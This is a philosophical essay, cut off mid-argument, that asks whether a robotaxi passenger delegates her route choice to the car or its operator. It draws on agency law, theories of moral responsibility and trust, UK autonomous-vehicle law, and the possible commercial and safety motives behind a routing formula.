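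Buying a service is harder to separate from delegation, because a good business also tries to please its customers. A diner who orders tomato soup leaves many decisions to the cook, such as how long to simmer it, but these were never hers to make. If she instead tells the chef to bring whatever is best today, she gives up a choice she would otherwise have made from the menu. So a purchase includes a delegation when the customer leaves open something that customers normally decide.

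The legal test for agency is narrower. *Agent and Principal*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, requires the agent to be subject to the other person's control, or right to control, over the manner and means of the work. Neither diner has that right over the kitchen, and a robotaxi passenger doesn't have it over the car. So the passenger may have delegated a choice to the operator in the ordinary sense without making the operator her legal agent.

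### Taking the decision back

Under the American Law Institute's rules, a principal can normally revoke an agent's authority even if she promised not to, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes the official commentary, under which a principal's right of control presupposes that she can assess the agent's work, instruct him and end the relationship at any point.

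A definition of delegation would be too strong if it required that the principal always be able to revoke the permission while it is being used. Before an operation, a patient may tell her surgeon to decide, after seeing the tumour, how much tissue to remove. She can't revoke that permission under anaesthetic, which is when the surgeon uses it. American law allows similar delegation over longer periods, since a written document can keep an agent's authority in force after the principal has lost the capacity to decide for herself.

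Ulysses is the most famous person to deliberately give up the power to revoke a decision he has delegated. In Homer's *Odyssey*, he wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he asks to be released. When he hears the song, he signals with his eyebrows to be freed, and two of the crew add more rope.

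This is binding oneself in advance, and it differs from delegation mainly because the crew has nothing to decide. They are told to keep Ulysses tied until the ship is past the Sirens. He made the decision himself and used the crew to protect it from his later self. If he had asked his lieutenant to judge when it was safe to untie him, he would have delegated that judgement, and for an hour or so he could not have taken it back. Under the American rules, signalling with his eyebrows to be untied would probably have counted as notice that he was revoking the crew's authority, and they would have lost it while he still needed to be tied.

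A person can therefore delegate a decision without being able to take it back at every moment. But if she can never take it back, it is hard to see how the decision is still hers. A woman who sells her house no longer decides the colour of the front door, and if the new owner chooses a colour she likes, he isn't choosing it for her. Lending a power is different, even if the lender lacks it for a while. *Delegation Management Modeling in a Security Policy based Environment* (2013), which deals with access to computer systems, calls delegation "monotonic" if the person delegating keeps the power and shares it, and "non-monotonic" if she loses it for the duration. For example, a manager who delegates the signing of invoices might still sign them alongside her deputy, or she might be unable to sign until she returns from leave.

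The revocability condition can then be weaker, requiring only that the power expires on its own or that the principal can withdraw it. The definition hardly needs to state this separately, because it mostly follows from the decision still being the principal's. A lifelong, irrevocable power to run somebody's affairs for her own good would be a borderline case, perhaps closer to guardianship than to delegation.

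### Who answers for the choice

Hobbes held that when an actor makes an agreement, it binds the author "no lesse than if he had made it himselfe", but only if it falls within the authority the author gave him. An author who gives authority "without stint", meaning without limit, owns everything the actor does in his name.

*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) applies this idea to a case much like the rerouted ride. Jacinta is riding to the supermarket in her self-driving car, which avoids a traffic jam by taking a street beside a park, where trees cast striped shadows across the road. A small child runs out from behind parked cars. Because of the shadows, the sensors miss the child for a few seconds, and the car hits and injures the child. Nobody foresaw this, and by the time the car prompted Jacinta to take over, she could not have prevented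 it.

Many philosophers think a person is responsible only for what she could control and foresee, so it can seem that nobody is responsible for the child's injury. Porter replies that delegation always involves giving up some control. The principal sets the task in motion, and the delegate carries it out in her place and with her authority. Porter thinks these features together make the results attributable to the principal as if she had acted herself. Jacinta isn't the only principal, since regulators approved the car for the road and engineers set the limits within which it chooses. Those limits make the car what Porter calls a bound delegate.

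We can attribute a harm to someone without blaming her for it. But Porter thinks that even careful principals are to blame for an unforeseen harm if their purpose didn't justify the risk, and doubts whether Jacinta's convenience did. Porter admits that this standard is strict. It may be too strict, because Jacinta would also have put children at risk by driving to the supermarket herself, and most people would not blame a careful driver for an accident she could not have foreseen.

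*Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Dodig Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein, 2025) proposes a rival view, in which responsibility is a role within a system, shared by people and machines. This could help decide who should check the sensors or report faults. It offers much less to the child's parents, who would want Jacinta or the engineers to explain the choice and apologise for it.

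The answerability condition is weaker than Porter's principle. A principal has to answer for *having delegated*, which covers whom she chose, what she left open and whether she had reason to trust the delegate. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls part of this trust calibration, which means matching one's trust to what the delegate can do. The sister who leaves the booking to her brother, knowing that he always forgets, has calibrated her trust badly.

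Being answerable for a decision probably isn't part of delegating it. A five-year-old who lets her older brother pick her ice cream has delegated the choice, but nobody would hold her accountable for it. A responsible adult who delegates is answerable because adults are answerable for most things they do on purpose, including taking bad advice.

That also applies to consenting to a risk. A patient who agrees to an operation with a 1% chance of infection accepts that she may get an infection, but nobody uses her power to decide whether she does. If she lets the surgeon decide how much tissue to remove, she can ask afterwards whether that was the right choice for her. It would be odd to ask this about an infection, although she could ask whether the hospital had been careful.

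To delegate a decision is to give another the power to settle, on one's behalf, a matter that is one's own to settle. This definition includes ownership, discretion and benefit. Ownership also makes the delegation revocable, since it requires that the power be only on loan. Answerability normally follows when the principal is a responsible adult.

### The five conditions in the rerouted ride

Ownership is the condition that a sceptic would attack first, because a robotaxi passenger doesn't choose the streets and so may seem, like a bus passenger, to have had no choice of route to hand over. The condition holds if the decision is described as which streets she herself travels down. The operator decides where its car may go, but she could decide her own route until she booked, and in an ordinary taxi she could have gone on deciding it during the ride. The robotaxi also makes this trip only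 because she booked it, while the bus would have gone the same way without its passenger.

The software also appears to exercise discretion, since it compared the blocked route, route A and route B, and took A without asking. It is a tightly bound delegate, because the operator's formula determined the result. If a machine can't be a delegate at all, the obvious candidate is the operator that wrote the formula. In either case, the car is what *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls a "delegated system", meaning anything that works under a mandate but falls short of being an agent.

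It is not entirely clear what she left open. The app showed her a planned route when she booked. If she agreed to that route, the car departed from her instructions when it rerouted. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this critical help, in which the delegate achieves the result but changes the plan. If she agreed only to a destination, the reroute was an ordinary use of an open delegation. The second reading is more plausible for most passengers, who don't look closely at the map, but it might not be for someone who checked the route for a particular street.

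The reroute as a whole meets the benefit condition, because it serves her purpose of getting across town and saves her ten minutes of driving. It is less clear that the choice of A over B was made for her benefit. The operator's penalty for left turns determined that choice, and the operator may have its own interest in avoiding them.

The passenger can end the ride, but she has no control that lets her take back only the choice of route. The car's power to choose the route ends when she arrives, at most 17 minutes later if nothing else goes wrong. These limits are enough to make the delegation a loan of power, but they don't give her the continuous control that agency law expects.

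As for answerability, her friends can reasonably ask why she took a robotaxi if it makes her late. She would have much less to answer for if the car hit somebody on route A. Under Porter's principle, that harm would probably be attributable to both her and the operator, since she started the trip. But she didn't choose A and couldn't compare its risks with B's, so any blame for that choice belongs with the people who set the formula.

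The provisional verdict is that she delegated the choice of route, with the benefit condition in most doubt.

### Authority over a detour she never pictured

When the passenger tapped the button to start the ride, the crash hadn't happened yet, and she had never thought of the car taking route A. One could argue that she therefore never authorised it to do so. The argument is that giving somebody authority over a choice requires intending that they make it, and nobody can intend something they have never thought of.

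The claim about what people can intend is the weak point. A woman who invites everybody in her office to a party has invited the colleague who started that morning, even if she doesn't know he exists, because her general intention covers him. Similarly, a passenger can intend for the car to find a route to her destination without having a particular route in mind.

Agency law depends on this kind of general authority because, as Sitkoff notes, principals can rarely spell everything out in advance. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares an agent's authority to a specification in computer science. The law fills the gaps with "implied authority", which covers what the agent reasonably understands the task to need. In an example from *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, an agent given an urgent task and no instructions about how to do it probably has implied authority to pay for expensive FedEx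 delivery. Outside agency law, *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of approving each action.

General authority still has limits. A principal can consent in advance to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, but under the American Law Institute's rules, she must consent either to a specific act or to a specified type of act that she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. That test seems sensible for detours too. Traffic jams are predictable in a city, so a passenger who never pictured this particular jam has still agreed to detours around jams like it. Her agreement would not cover a two-hour detour through another town. An agent's authority also ends when circumstances change so much that he should realise the principal would no longer agree.

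The passenger's private reason for avoiding route A makes the case harder. Suppose the brother books the restaurant where his sister's former husband works. He had no authority to book it if he knew about the job, because he could not reasonably have believed that she wanted to eat there. If he didn't know, he acted within his authority, and she did authorise the booking, though it will give her an awful evening. The operator is like the brother who didn't know. This may seem unfair to the passenger, but if a delegate had authority only for the choices his principal would have made herself, he would have to know her mind completely, and she would gain little by leaving him any discretion.

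Unlike the passenger, the sister could have told her brother to avoid that restaurant, so her silence gave him some reason to think she had no objection. The passenger had nowhere in the app to list streets to avoid. The planned route didn't go past the building either, so looking at the map before booking would not have warned her. Her silence is therefore much weaker evidence that she would accept route A, and the operator, which designed the app, has less right to rely on it. She still gave the software general authority to reroute, but it is doubtful that she meant it to have no exceptions.

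A delegate who is unsure can ask. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) discusses training AI agents to be "humble", or uncertain about what their principals want, so that they ask more often. *Toward a Science of Intent* gives a rule for when to ask. The system estimates the probability that an action falls within its authority and acts without asking only if

probability that the action is authorised ≥ threshold for an action of that severity

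where the threshold never falls as the severity rises. Suppose the software estimates that 98% of passengers would accept route A. If the threshold is 90% for trivial matters and 99.5% for serious ones, it should simply go if the choice is trivial and ask if it is serious.

The routes differ by only two minutes of driving time, so the software would presumably treat the choice as trivial. The choice is serious for a woman avoiding a violent former partner, but nothing on the map would raise the score. Asking her before the turn would have protected her, but the software can't identify which passengers have such a reason, so it would also have to ask the 98 in every hundred who don't.

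## How delegation differs from relying on a tool

To delegate her choice of route, a robotaxi passenger has to give somebody or something the power to make that choice for her. But people often use machines without giving them power over anything. A woman who presses 5 in a lift has chosen the floor herself, and the lift just takes her there. A sceptic could say the same of a robotaxi and its passenger's destination.

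In a busy building, a lift's controller does choose the order of the stops, so the woman may stop at the second and third floors on her way to the fifth. She hasn't delegated that choice, because in a shared lift it was never hers, whereas she could choose her route across town until she booked the robotaxi. The lift is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a machine makes a choice that would otherwise belong to its user.

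### From a paper map to a robotaxi

| Means of travel | Who sets the destination | Who picks the way | Who carries it out | Can the traveller refuse one turn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper map | Traveller | Traveller | Traveller | Yes |
| Lift | Traveller | Nobody, as there is one shaft | Lift | There are no turns, but she can get out early |
| Navigation app | Traveller | Traveller, on the app's suggestion | Traveller | Yes, by driving past it |
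| Horse | Rider | Rider, though the horse picks its footing | Horse | Yes, with the reins |
| Taxi with a driver | Passenger | Driver, unless she asks for a route | Driver | Yes, by speaking up |
| Her own self-driving car | Owner | Software, under the maker's settings | Software | Only by taking over, if the car has controls |
| Robotaxi | Passenger | Software, under the operator's settings | Software | No, though she can add a stop or end the ride |

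*Who does what in seven ways of getting somewhere.*

A map is a clear example of a tool. The mapmaker has made some choices for the traveller, such as leaving out an alley, and these limit the routes she considers. But she still works out the route and walks it herself.

The horse is a harder case. People normally steer horses, but a horse knows its way home, and a farmer who dozes off in his cart may wake up in his own yard after the horse has picked every turn. It would still be odd to say that the farmer delegated the route to the horse. He relied on a habit that happened to suit him, since the horse went home for its feed and would have gone the same way with an empty cart.

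A taxi driver takes a turning because the passenger wants to get to the station. A robotaxi is like the driver in that it is on its route only because somebody booked a trip across town, but it is like a horse in that it doesn't understand what the passenger wants or why.

### Advice and execution

Suppose the woman in the hypothetical ride drives herself, using a navigation app with the same formula as the robotaxi. After the crash, the app recommends route A. She sees the street name, remembers the building and drives on. The app searches again from her new position and directs her down B.

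The app didn't need information about the building. Gaps in an adviser's information often do little harm, because the person taking the advice can add what she knows before acting on it. If the machine also carries out its own recommendation, nobody adds the missing information before it acts.

A robotaxi both chooses a street and drives down it, with no decision by the passenger in between. Carrying out an action doesn't by itself make a machine more than a tool, since a lift does that too, but a lift has no route to choose. A navigation app leaves the driving to its user. If the robotaxi showed the passenger two routes and waited for her to tap one, it would do just as much driving, but she would be choosing the route.

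In practice the contrast is less sharp. Many drivers follow an app's voice without thinking, and a driver on a fast, unfamiliar road with two seconds to pick a lane can hardly weigh the alternatives. Such a driver has stopped using her judgement, but she can start again at any moment, so she hasn't handed over her route as completely as a robotaxi passenger has. If the app directed her down a street she wanted to avoid, she could keep going, which the passenger can't do. The police also treat her as the one who decides, and will fine her if she follows the app the wrong way up a one-way street.

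### Whether the car acts together with its passenger

A tool doesn't normally act at all, so one way to show that a robotaxi is more than a tool would be to show that it acts. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that automated cars do act, but never on their own. He distinguishes four grades of agency according to what an agent can do, each within a limited area such as traffic:

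1. Basic agency is pursuing a goal in a way that responds to the surroundings. The philosopher Philip Pettit's example is a simple robot that moves around a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket.
2. Principled agency is pursuing a goal within rules, as a footballer does who tries to score without handling the ball.
3. Supervised and deferential agency is principled agency under an authority who can stop the agent or take over, such as a referee.
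4. Responsible agency requires the ability to understand criticism and to defend or change what one does in response.

An automated car has basic agency because it uses its sensors and a model of its surroundings to head for a destination. It has principled agency because it follows traffic rules. It is also supervised, either by a person inside who can take over or by engineers who monitor the cars and update the software. But it lacks the fourth grade of agency because it can't discuss its reasons or take responsibility for what it does.

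Nyholm then asks whether a supervised agent acts alone or with its supervisor, and compares the car to a small child. A child who plays with its toys while its parents watch is acting on its own. If a parent tells the child to rake leaves and watches to see that it does the job properly, the two are gardening together, even if the child does most of the work. The difference is who set the goal. The car doesn't choose where to go, so its agency is collaborative, like that of the child raking leaves.

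This matters to Nyholm because it affects who is to blame. If an adult takes an armed child along to rob a bank and the child does most of the work, the adult is still the one responsible. In the same way, he argues, people can't escape responsibility for an automated car by saying that it acted independently, because they started the collaboration and they supervise and manage it.

The parent of the child with the rake both sets the goal and supervises, whereas a robotaxi's passenger sets the goal and its operator supervises. Nyholm discusses a similar split in a car that a traveller owns but the manufacturer monitors and updates. He says the traveller sets the goal and the company determines how the car reaches it. He leaves open which of them is more responsible for what the car does.

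His remark fits the reroute well, since the passenger chose the destination and the operator set the penalty for left turns. It fits less well if she wants to avoid route A because it passes a particular building. Staying away from that building is then one of her ends, and the company's choice of means defeats it.

### The car as an instrument

Köhler (2020) replies to this argument in *Instrumental Robots*. He agrees that automated cars are supervised agents but denies that a supervised agent must be acting together with anybody. He calls the cars minimal agents, meaning that, like animals and young children, they can pursue goals but can't be morally responsible.

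Two friends out for a walk are doing something together, while two strangers who happen to walk side by side are not. Philosophers generally explain the difference by the friends' shared intention, though they disagree about what this involves. Margaret Gilbert thinks it involves commitments that oblige each person to do her part, which rules out a car, since a car can't have obligations. John Searle thinks it involves a basic biological capacity to form intentions beginning with "we", which a car also lacks.

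Michael Bratman's theory is less demanding, and Köhler considers it Nyholm's best hope. For two agents to intend to drive home together, Bratman requires that:

1. each intends that they drive home;
2. each intends that they do so because of both these intentions, and by way of detailed plans that fit together;
3. both know all this, and know that the other knows it.

Köhler argues that a ride in an automated car needn't meet even the first condition. The passenger may intend to use the car to get home, and the car may intend, in whatever sense it intends anything, to drive to a certain place. The car can do its job well without either of them intending that *they* drive home.

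One could object that the parent and child aren't equals either, so the right model is a group with somebody in charge. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro extended Bratman's theory to such groups by adding that the subordinate adopts the superior's orders as part of his own plan. Köhler replies that Shapiro's version still begins with a shared intention.

The reroute supports Köhler. Bratman's second condition requires both parties to intend their detailed plans to fit together. The woman's plan excluded route A, but the car rerouted onto it. If two friends had been driving home together, one would have mentioned the conflict and the other might have given way, but the car's software doesn't check for such conflicts.

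Köhler argues instead that people use automated cars as instruments, as they already use horses for travel and dogs for finding drugs. This use comes with familiar duties. A dog trainer must train the dog well enough for its job, make sure a handler can control it, and warn buyers about the risks. The handler must keep it from harming bystanders. Köhler thinks similar and even stricter duties apply to the designers and users of automated systems, who have more control. He sees no moral difference between using a dog and using a machine that isn't an agent at all if each has a 5% chance of harming a bystander.

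He also argues that unpredictability is no excuse. Someone who sends an armed robot into battle, knowing that nobody can predict what it will do, is reckless and therefore responsible for the result.

Köhler has the stronger argument about acting together. But his term "instrument" is broader than "tool" in the ordinary sense, which is a thing that carries out a choice its user has already made. His instruments include vehicles that "make independent decisions on what route to take". A robotaxi could therefore be an instrument for assigning blame and still settle something that its passenger left open.

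Both philosophers write about responsibility, mainly for harm, and not about self-governance. A prisoner in a police van isn't responsible for the van's route, but he doesn't govern it either. Responsibility can still be evidence of who made a decision, because people usually have to answer for the choices they make with tools. For example, a driver who finds a street on a map can't just point to the map when someone asks why she took that street.

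### If the car injures someone on route A

Suppose the rerouted car hits a cyclist on route A. With a lower penalty for left turns, the car would have taken route B and would not have hit the cyclist. The passenger started the trip, and one could ask what she is responsible for.

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2014), Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin consider several views of who is responsible for a crash. One is that users have a duty to watch the road and step in. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept this duty only while people can actually prevent accidents by intervening, and they doubt that people can once the cars drive better than the average human. German drivers had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres from 2005 through 2009, so the user of a safer car might have to stay alert for a danger that arises about every 2 million kilometres.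 Someone who travels 15,000 kilometres a year would take more than 130 years to cover that distance. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that the state defames someone if it blames her for a death she had no real chance of preventing. A robotaxi passenger has even less chance of preventing one, because she isn't allowed to touch the controls.

Another answer is that she took a risk by using a car at all. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept this, but argue that the cyclist's injury doesn't increase her share of the responsibility, because everybody who uses automated cars imposes much the same risk on others and she was merely unlucky that her car hit someone. They therefore think users should share the cost through a tax or mandatory insurance, which might depend partly on distance travelled. An operator could collect this in its fares, so she would pay for her travel but wouldn't have to answer for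 what the car did on the street.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin have to reject a common view about luck to reach this conclusion. Thomas Nagel held that a careless driver who kills a child is much more blameworthy than an equally careless driver who encounters nobody, while a faultless driver has nothing to reproach himself for. They reply that no driver is entirely faultless, since everyone who drives knowingly puts others at risk. They think it would be absurd if luck had no effect on a perfect driver's blame but a large effect once he fell slightly short. Their argument is persuasive about blame, though many people would still expect the passenger to feel worse about the cyclist than other riders do.

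Responsibility could also get lost between the passenger and the company. Replying to Nyholm in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, de Jong (2019) describes an automated car that crashes halfway to the grocery store because it was in the wrong place at the wrong time. She asks whether to blame the person who wanted groceries or the person behind the navigation software. Each of them is working with the car but not with the other, and their interests may differ.

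Nyholm suggested asking who supervises the car, who can start or stop it, whose preferences its driving style follows, who is best placed to observe it and who understands how it works. De Jong objects that the answers can be different people. This is a serious problem for privately owned cars, but less so for a robotaxi. The passenger can start the ride, ask the car to pull over and see what it does on the road, but otherwise the answer is mostly the operator.

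De Jong's worry still applies within the operator, though. One team may have chosen the penalty for left turns and another may have maintained the map, while an outside supplier built the sensors. The cyclist's family may want somebody to blame, and a little blame for each of forty people may not satisfy them. Köhler would say that if everyone took proper care and the risk was low enough, the injury was an accident and nobody is to blame. That is probably right in principle, but the family would first need to find out whether all forty took proper care.

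British law also makes companies responsible for the driving. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, some self-driving cars need a "user-in-charge", a person inside who is in a position to take control, and others don't. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. She normally loses this protection if the car asks her to take over and she doesn't do so in time.

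She also remains liable for unpaid tolls, though not for the steering, even if software picks the route and does all the driving. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), she will need to check whether the route involves a charge. This division of responsibility seems reasonable, since a person can check for a toll but can't watch for a cyclist every second of the trip.

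A robotaxi passenger is in a different position, because a car without a user-in-charge needs no responsible human inside. The toll rule doesn't apply to her. One company is responsible for how the car drives, and a licensed operator oversees the journey, though the same firm may do both. The Department for Transport compares the licensed operator's role to that of a bus operator.

The Act also makes it an offence to use a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone. Even if booking a ride counts as "using" the vehicle, a passenger has a defence if she didn't know, and couldn't reasonably have known, that the service was unlicensed.

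Most of these rules are not yet in practical use. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). A permit scheme for driverless passenger services opened on 15 May 2026, but Popa (2026) reported in September that no operator in London had completed the scheme's first stage (*Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Uber and Wayve instead began paid rides there with a licensed driver who remains legally responsible.

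The cyclist's compensation comes under a separate, earlier law. Since April 2021, that law has made the insurer directly liable for accidents that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. This is close to the shared scheme that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin wanted, because premiums spread the cost over many people.

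On most of these views, the passenger answers for booking the ride and perhaps for a share of the general risk, but not for the car's being on route A. If she had driven there with a map, she would have had to answer for the route too. Her lack of responsibility doesn't prove delegation, because somebody who presses a lift button isn't to blame if the doors crush a stranger's hand. But nobody would ask why the lift took that shaft, whereas the cyclist could sensibly ask why the car took A rather than B, and the operator would have to answer. Responsibility therefore helps identify who made the choice, but it can't show that the passenger handed it over, since a bus company also has to explain its routes even though its passengers never had that choice to hand over.

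### Trust and mere reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trusting is more than relying, though people often say they trust their cars. Her example was Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down. When we trust someone, we depend on their good will towards us, so they can betray us as well as disappoint us.

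Baier also described trust as letting someone else look after something one cares about, with some discretion over how to do it. She allowed that the trusted party could be a firm. The discretion has limits, and good intentions don't excuse exceeding them. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has broken the parents' trust.

By this test, the farmer merely relies on his horse, as office workers do on their lift. A taxi passenger trusts her driver, who would betray her by taking a longer route to increase the fare. A robotaxi's software has no good or ill will, so the passenger can only rely on it, but she can trust the company that operates it. If she learned that the company had known for weeks that route A was dangerous and had kept sending cars down it, she would feel that the company had betrayed her.

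C. Thi Nguyen thinks we can trust things as well as people and organisations. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), he argues that to trust something is to stop questioning it. A climber trusts her rope if, once she is on the rock, she no longer considers whether it will hold. People take the same attitude to the ground, their phones and their own memories, and they could hardly get anything done if they didn't. Nguyen thinks the climber could even feel something like betrayal if the rope snapped.

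Nguyen's kind of trust, in which a person stops questioning what she relies on, fits both a passenger who answers messages while the car reroutes and someone daydreaming in a lift. We can't use it to distinguish a delegate from a tool, and Nguyen didn't design it for that. But it helps explain how a passenger can lose track of a decision. She may have excellent grounds to stop asking whether the car will get her across town safely, and so stop looking at the map. The car's safety record, however, doesn't show whether she would mind going down route A. A lift has only one route, so someone riding in it doesn't miss a choice of route by not paying attention.

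Baier's distinction is more useful here because it identifies the operator as the party that could let the passenger down. It is only supporting evidence, because people can delegate without trust, as when someone with a tax return due tomorrow hands it to an accountant they think is dishonest.

### The argument that the car is only a tool

The sceptic's case can now be stated more carefully:

1. A delegate must be able to accept a power and answer for how he uses it.
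2. A robotaxi can't do either.
3. If a person uses a thing for her own purposes and it can't be a delegate, it is her tool.
4. A person who uses a tool keeps her choices, however much work the tool does.

So the passenger kept her choice of route, or at least gave it to nobody.

The automatic gearbox is a good example for the sceptic. It selects a gear using a formula the manufacturer wrote, and changes gear without the driver's approval. Drivers used to make this choice themselves, yet hardly anybody would say that the driver of an automatic has delegated her choice of gear.

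Nyholm and Köhler would both accept the second premise. The first is open to doubt, because a parent can let a small child decide where to start raking even if the child couldn't defend the decision. Even if the sceptic is right about the first premise, the third doesn't allow for the thing also being somebody else's tool. A bus serves its passengers' purposes, but it is the company's tool for running a service, and the company determines where it goes. The fourth premise is true of maps and hammers but not of the hypothetical ride, in which the woman travels down A although she would have chosen B.

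The best reply therefore accepts that the car is a tool and asks whose tool it is:

1. Until she booked, the passenger could decide which streets she would travel down.
2. After the crash, two open routes led to her destination, and the weights in the formula determined which one the car took.
3. People at the operator set those weights and can change them.
4. By booking, she let the operator's weights settle her route so that she could get across town, and she kept no means of refusing a particular street.
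5. The operator can accept a power and answer for how it uses it.

The passenger gave the operator the power to choose her route on her behalf, and the car is the tool the operator uses to exercise that power.

The third premise can hold even though the engineer who chose 1.5 minutes never heard of this crash and nobody at the company picked route A. A taxi firm that forbids its drivers to turn left at a certain junction has likewise decided something about thousands of trips it will never hear of. The premise is weaker for software trained on data, because it may contain no figure for left turns that anybody wrote. The company might then have only a vague answer when the cyclist asks why the car was there. Even so, the company, unlike its passengers, can retrain the software.

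The fourth premise depends on the weights being set for the passenger's sake, which is doubtful if the operator has its own reasons for avoiding left turns. If they weren't set for her sake, she has still lost the choice to the operator, but calling this delegation would be misleading.

The gearbox raises a different difficulty, because its manufacturer also set the formula in advance. If the reply works for robotaxis, it might seem to follow that drivers delegate their choice of gear to the manufacturer. One answer is that a gear is almost always just a means. Hardly anyone has a personal reason to avoid third gear, so the formula rarely conflicts with anything the driver cares about. Another answer is that the manufacturer of an ordinary gearbox has no control over it after selling the car, whereas a robotaxi operator can still change how the route is chosen. If the operator removed the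 penalty for left turns tonight, the same crash tomorrow would send its passengers down B.

A privately owned self-driving car falls in between, especially if its manufacturer can update the software. Much would depend on the settings. Suppose the woman owned such a car, removed the penalty for left turns and entered a five-minute penalty for route A. After the crash, A would score 22 and B 15, and the car would take B without asking her. It would select and drive the route as a robotaxi does, but it would be carrying out a choice she had already made.

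## Whose interests the robotaxi serves when it picks the route

A delegate is supposed to use the principal's power for her benefit. That would be easy to arrange if the passenger owned the car and had entered the penalties herself, but a robotaxi's route comes from the operator's formula, and the operator has interests of its own. In the hypothetical ride, the car took route A, which took 17 minutes, because the operator's formula adds a penalty of 1.5 minutes for each difficult left turn. Route B would have taken 15 minutes. The passenger delegated the choice between A and B if the operator set that penalty for her sake, but she may not have if the operator set it for some other reason.

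### What may enter the formula besides her time

Crash risk is the best-documented factor. Waymo warns riders that trips may take longer because its cars drive with extra care. It also says its cars may change course when they encounter a situation that is difficult to navigate. The passenger benefits if the car avoids a junction where collisions are common. But if an average human driver could manage the junction and only the software struggles with it, she loses time because of a weakness in the operator's product.

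Sometimes the operator ends a ride before the car reaches its destination. Benzinga reported in *Waymo's Solution After Cutting A Ride Short?* (May 2026) that Waymo had done this after its operations team learned of a planned protest. The customer, Sam Schwartz, said support staff suggested getting another ride, "probably Uber or Lyft". Stopping kept the car out of trouble and may have done the same for Schwartz.

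An operator also wants to keep its fleet busy. This usually suits the passenger, because a car that drops her off sooner can collect somebody else sooner. Waymo doesn't charge more for a detour, so a slow route takes up the car's time without earning anything extra. A dishonest taxi driver has the opposite incentive, because a longer route can raise the fare. The Los Angeles Board of Taxicab Commissioners' *Taxicab Rules and Regulations* (2021) defines a taximeter as charging for time and distance, and requires taxi companies to repay passengers whom their drivers overcharge. An operator's interest in its fleet could still conflict with a passenger's interest in arriving early. As a hypothetical example, it might send her car down a slow street to update its map.

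Energy is another possible factor. Fossa's analysis assumes an owned car, and he says shared cars need separate treatment. Energy is one reason they do. An owner pays for her own electricity and tyres, so a slower but smoother route saves her money. In a robotaxi, the operator keeps the saving and the passenger has the longer trip. Fossa mentions low energy use and less wear as possible future benefits of centrally managed traffic, but doesn't claim that operators already choose routes this way. Waymo's explanation of rerouting doesn't mention energy, fleet use or advertising.

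Critics fear advertising more than any other influence on the route. Los Angeles allows commercial advertising in and on taxis, but those ads don't change where the taxi goes. Fossa worries that companies could accept payment to route passengers past shops. He grants that some passengers might welcome such trips, but wants companies to ask for consent first. He presents the practice as a risk for designers to prevent, and doesn't claim that any operator does it.

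### What the penalty for a left turn could stand for

The company's liability for crashes may affect the formula too. In *When Engineering Meets Economics*, Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser describe the manufacturer of an automated car as trying to minimise the sum of its production costs and expected crash losses. The regulator chooses the liability rule to minimise the total cost of precautions and crashes to everybody. A company that must pay for more of the damage its cars cause has more reason to be careful.

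Some invented figures show how this could decide a route. Suppose each difficult left turn causes 30 cents of crash damage on average, of which 10 cents is the risk to the passenger and 20 cents the risk to other people. Suppose also that the operator values a minute of her time at 20 cents. If it counts all the damage, the penalty is

30 cents ÷ 20 cents per minute = 1.5 minutes a turn

In the hypothetical ride, this penalty gives route B a score of 18, so the car takes A. If the law made the operator pay for only half the damage, and the operator counted only what it had to pay, the penalty would fall to 0.75 minutes. Route B would then score 16.5, and the car would take B. A change in liability law could therefore change the passenger's route even if the traffic and what she wanted stayed the same.

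If the formula counted only the danger to the passenger, it would add half a minute for each turn, and the car would again take B. With these figures, the car takes A only because the formula also counts the risk to other people. The operator isn't disloyal to the passenger in counting that risk. She would have no right to tell a taxi driver to ignore the cyclists, so she can't give an operator permission to ignore them either.

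The same 1.5-minute penalty could instead reflect the operator's own interests. If the real damage were only 15 cents a turn, the penalty should be 0.75 minutes, but an operator afraid of bad publicity might double it. Police in California can now issue a notice to the company when a driverless car commits a moving violation, although there are no specified penalties, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A company whose software sometimes mishandles a certain turn might route around it to avoid the notices.

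Advertising money could enter the formula in the same way. Suppose there were no penalty for left turns, and a shop on route A paid the operator 60 cents for each passenger who went past. At 20 cents a minute, the payment would take three minutes off route A's score. A would then score 14 and B 15, so the car would take A. The passenger could not tell from the route alone whether the operator was protecting cyclists, its reputation or its income from the shop.

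### A hundred cars and a side street

Even an operator with no selfish motives has more than one passenger to serve. Suppose a crash diverts 100 cars, each carrying one passenger, and there are two ways around it. The main road takes 20 minutes however many cars use it. The side street is shorter but narrow, and its travel time depends on x, the number of cars that take it:

minutes on the side street = 10 + x/5

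The economist Arthur Pigou discussed a similar choice between two roads in 1920. If each car takes whichever road is faster for its own passenger, cars will keep turning into the side street until it is no faster than the main road. This happens at 50 cars, because 10 + 50/5 = 20. Everybody then needs 20 minutes, the same as if the side street did not exist.

The total time for all 100 passengers is

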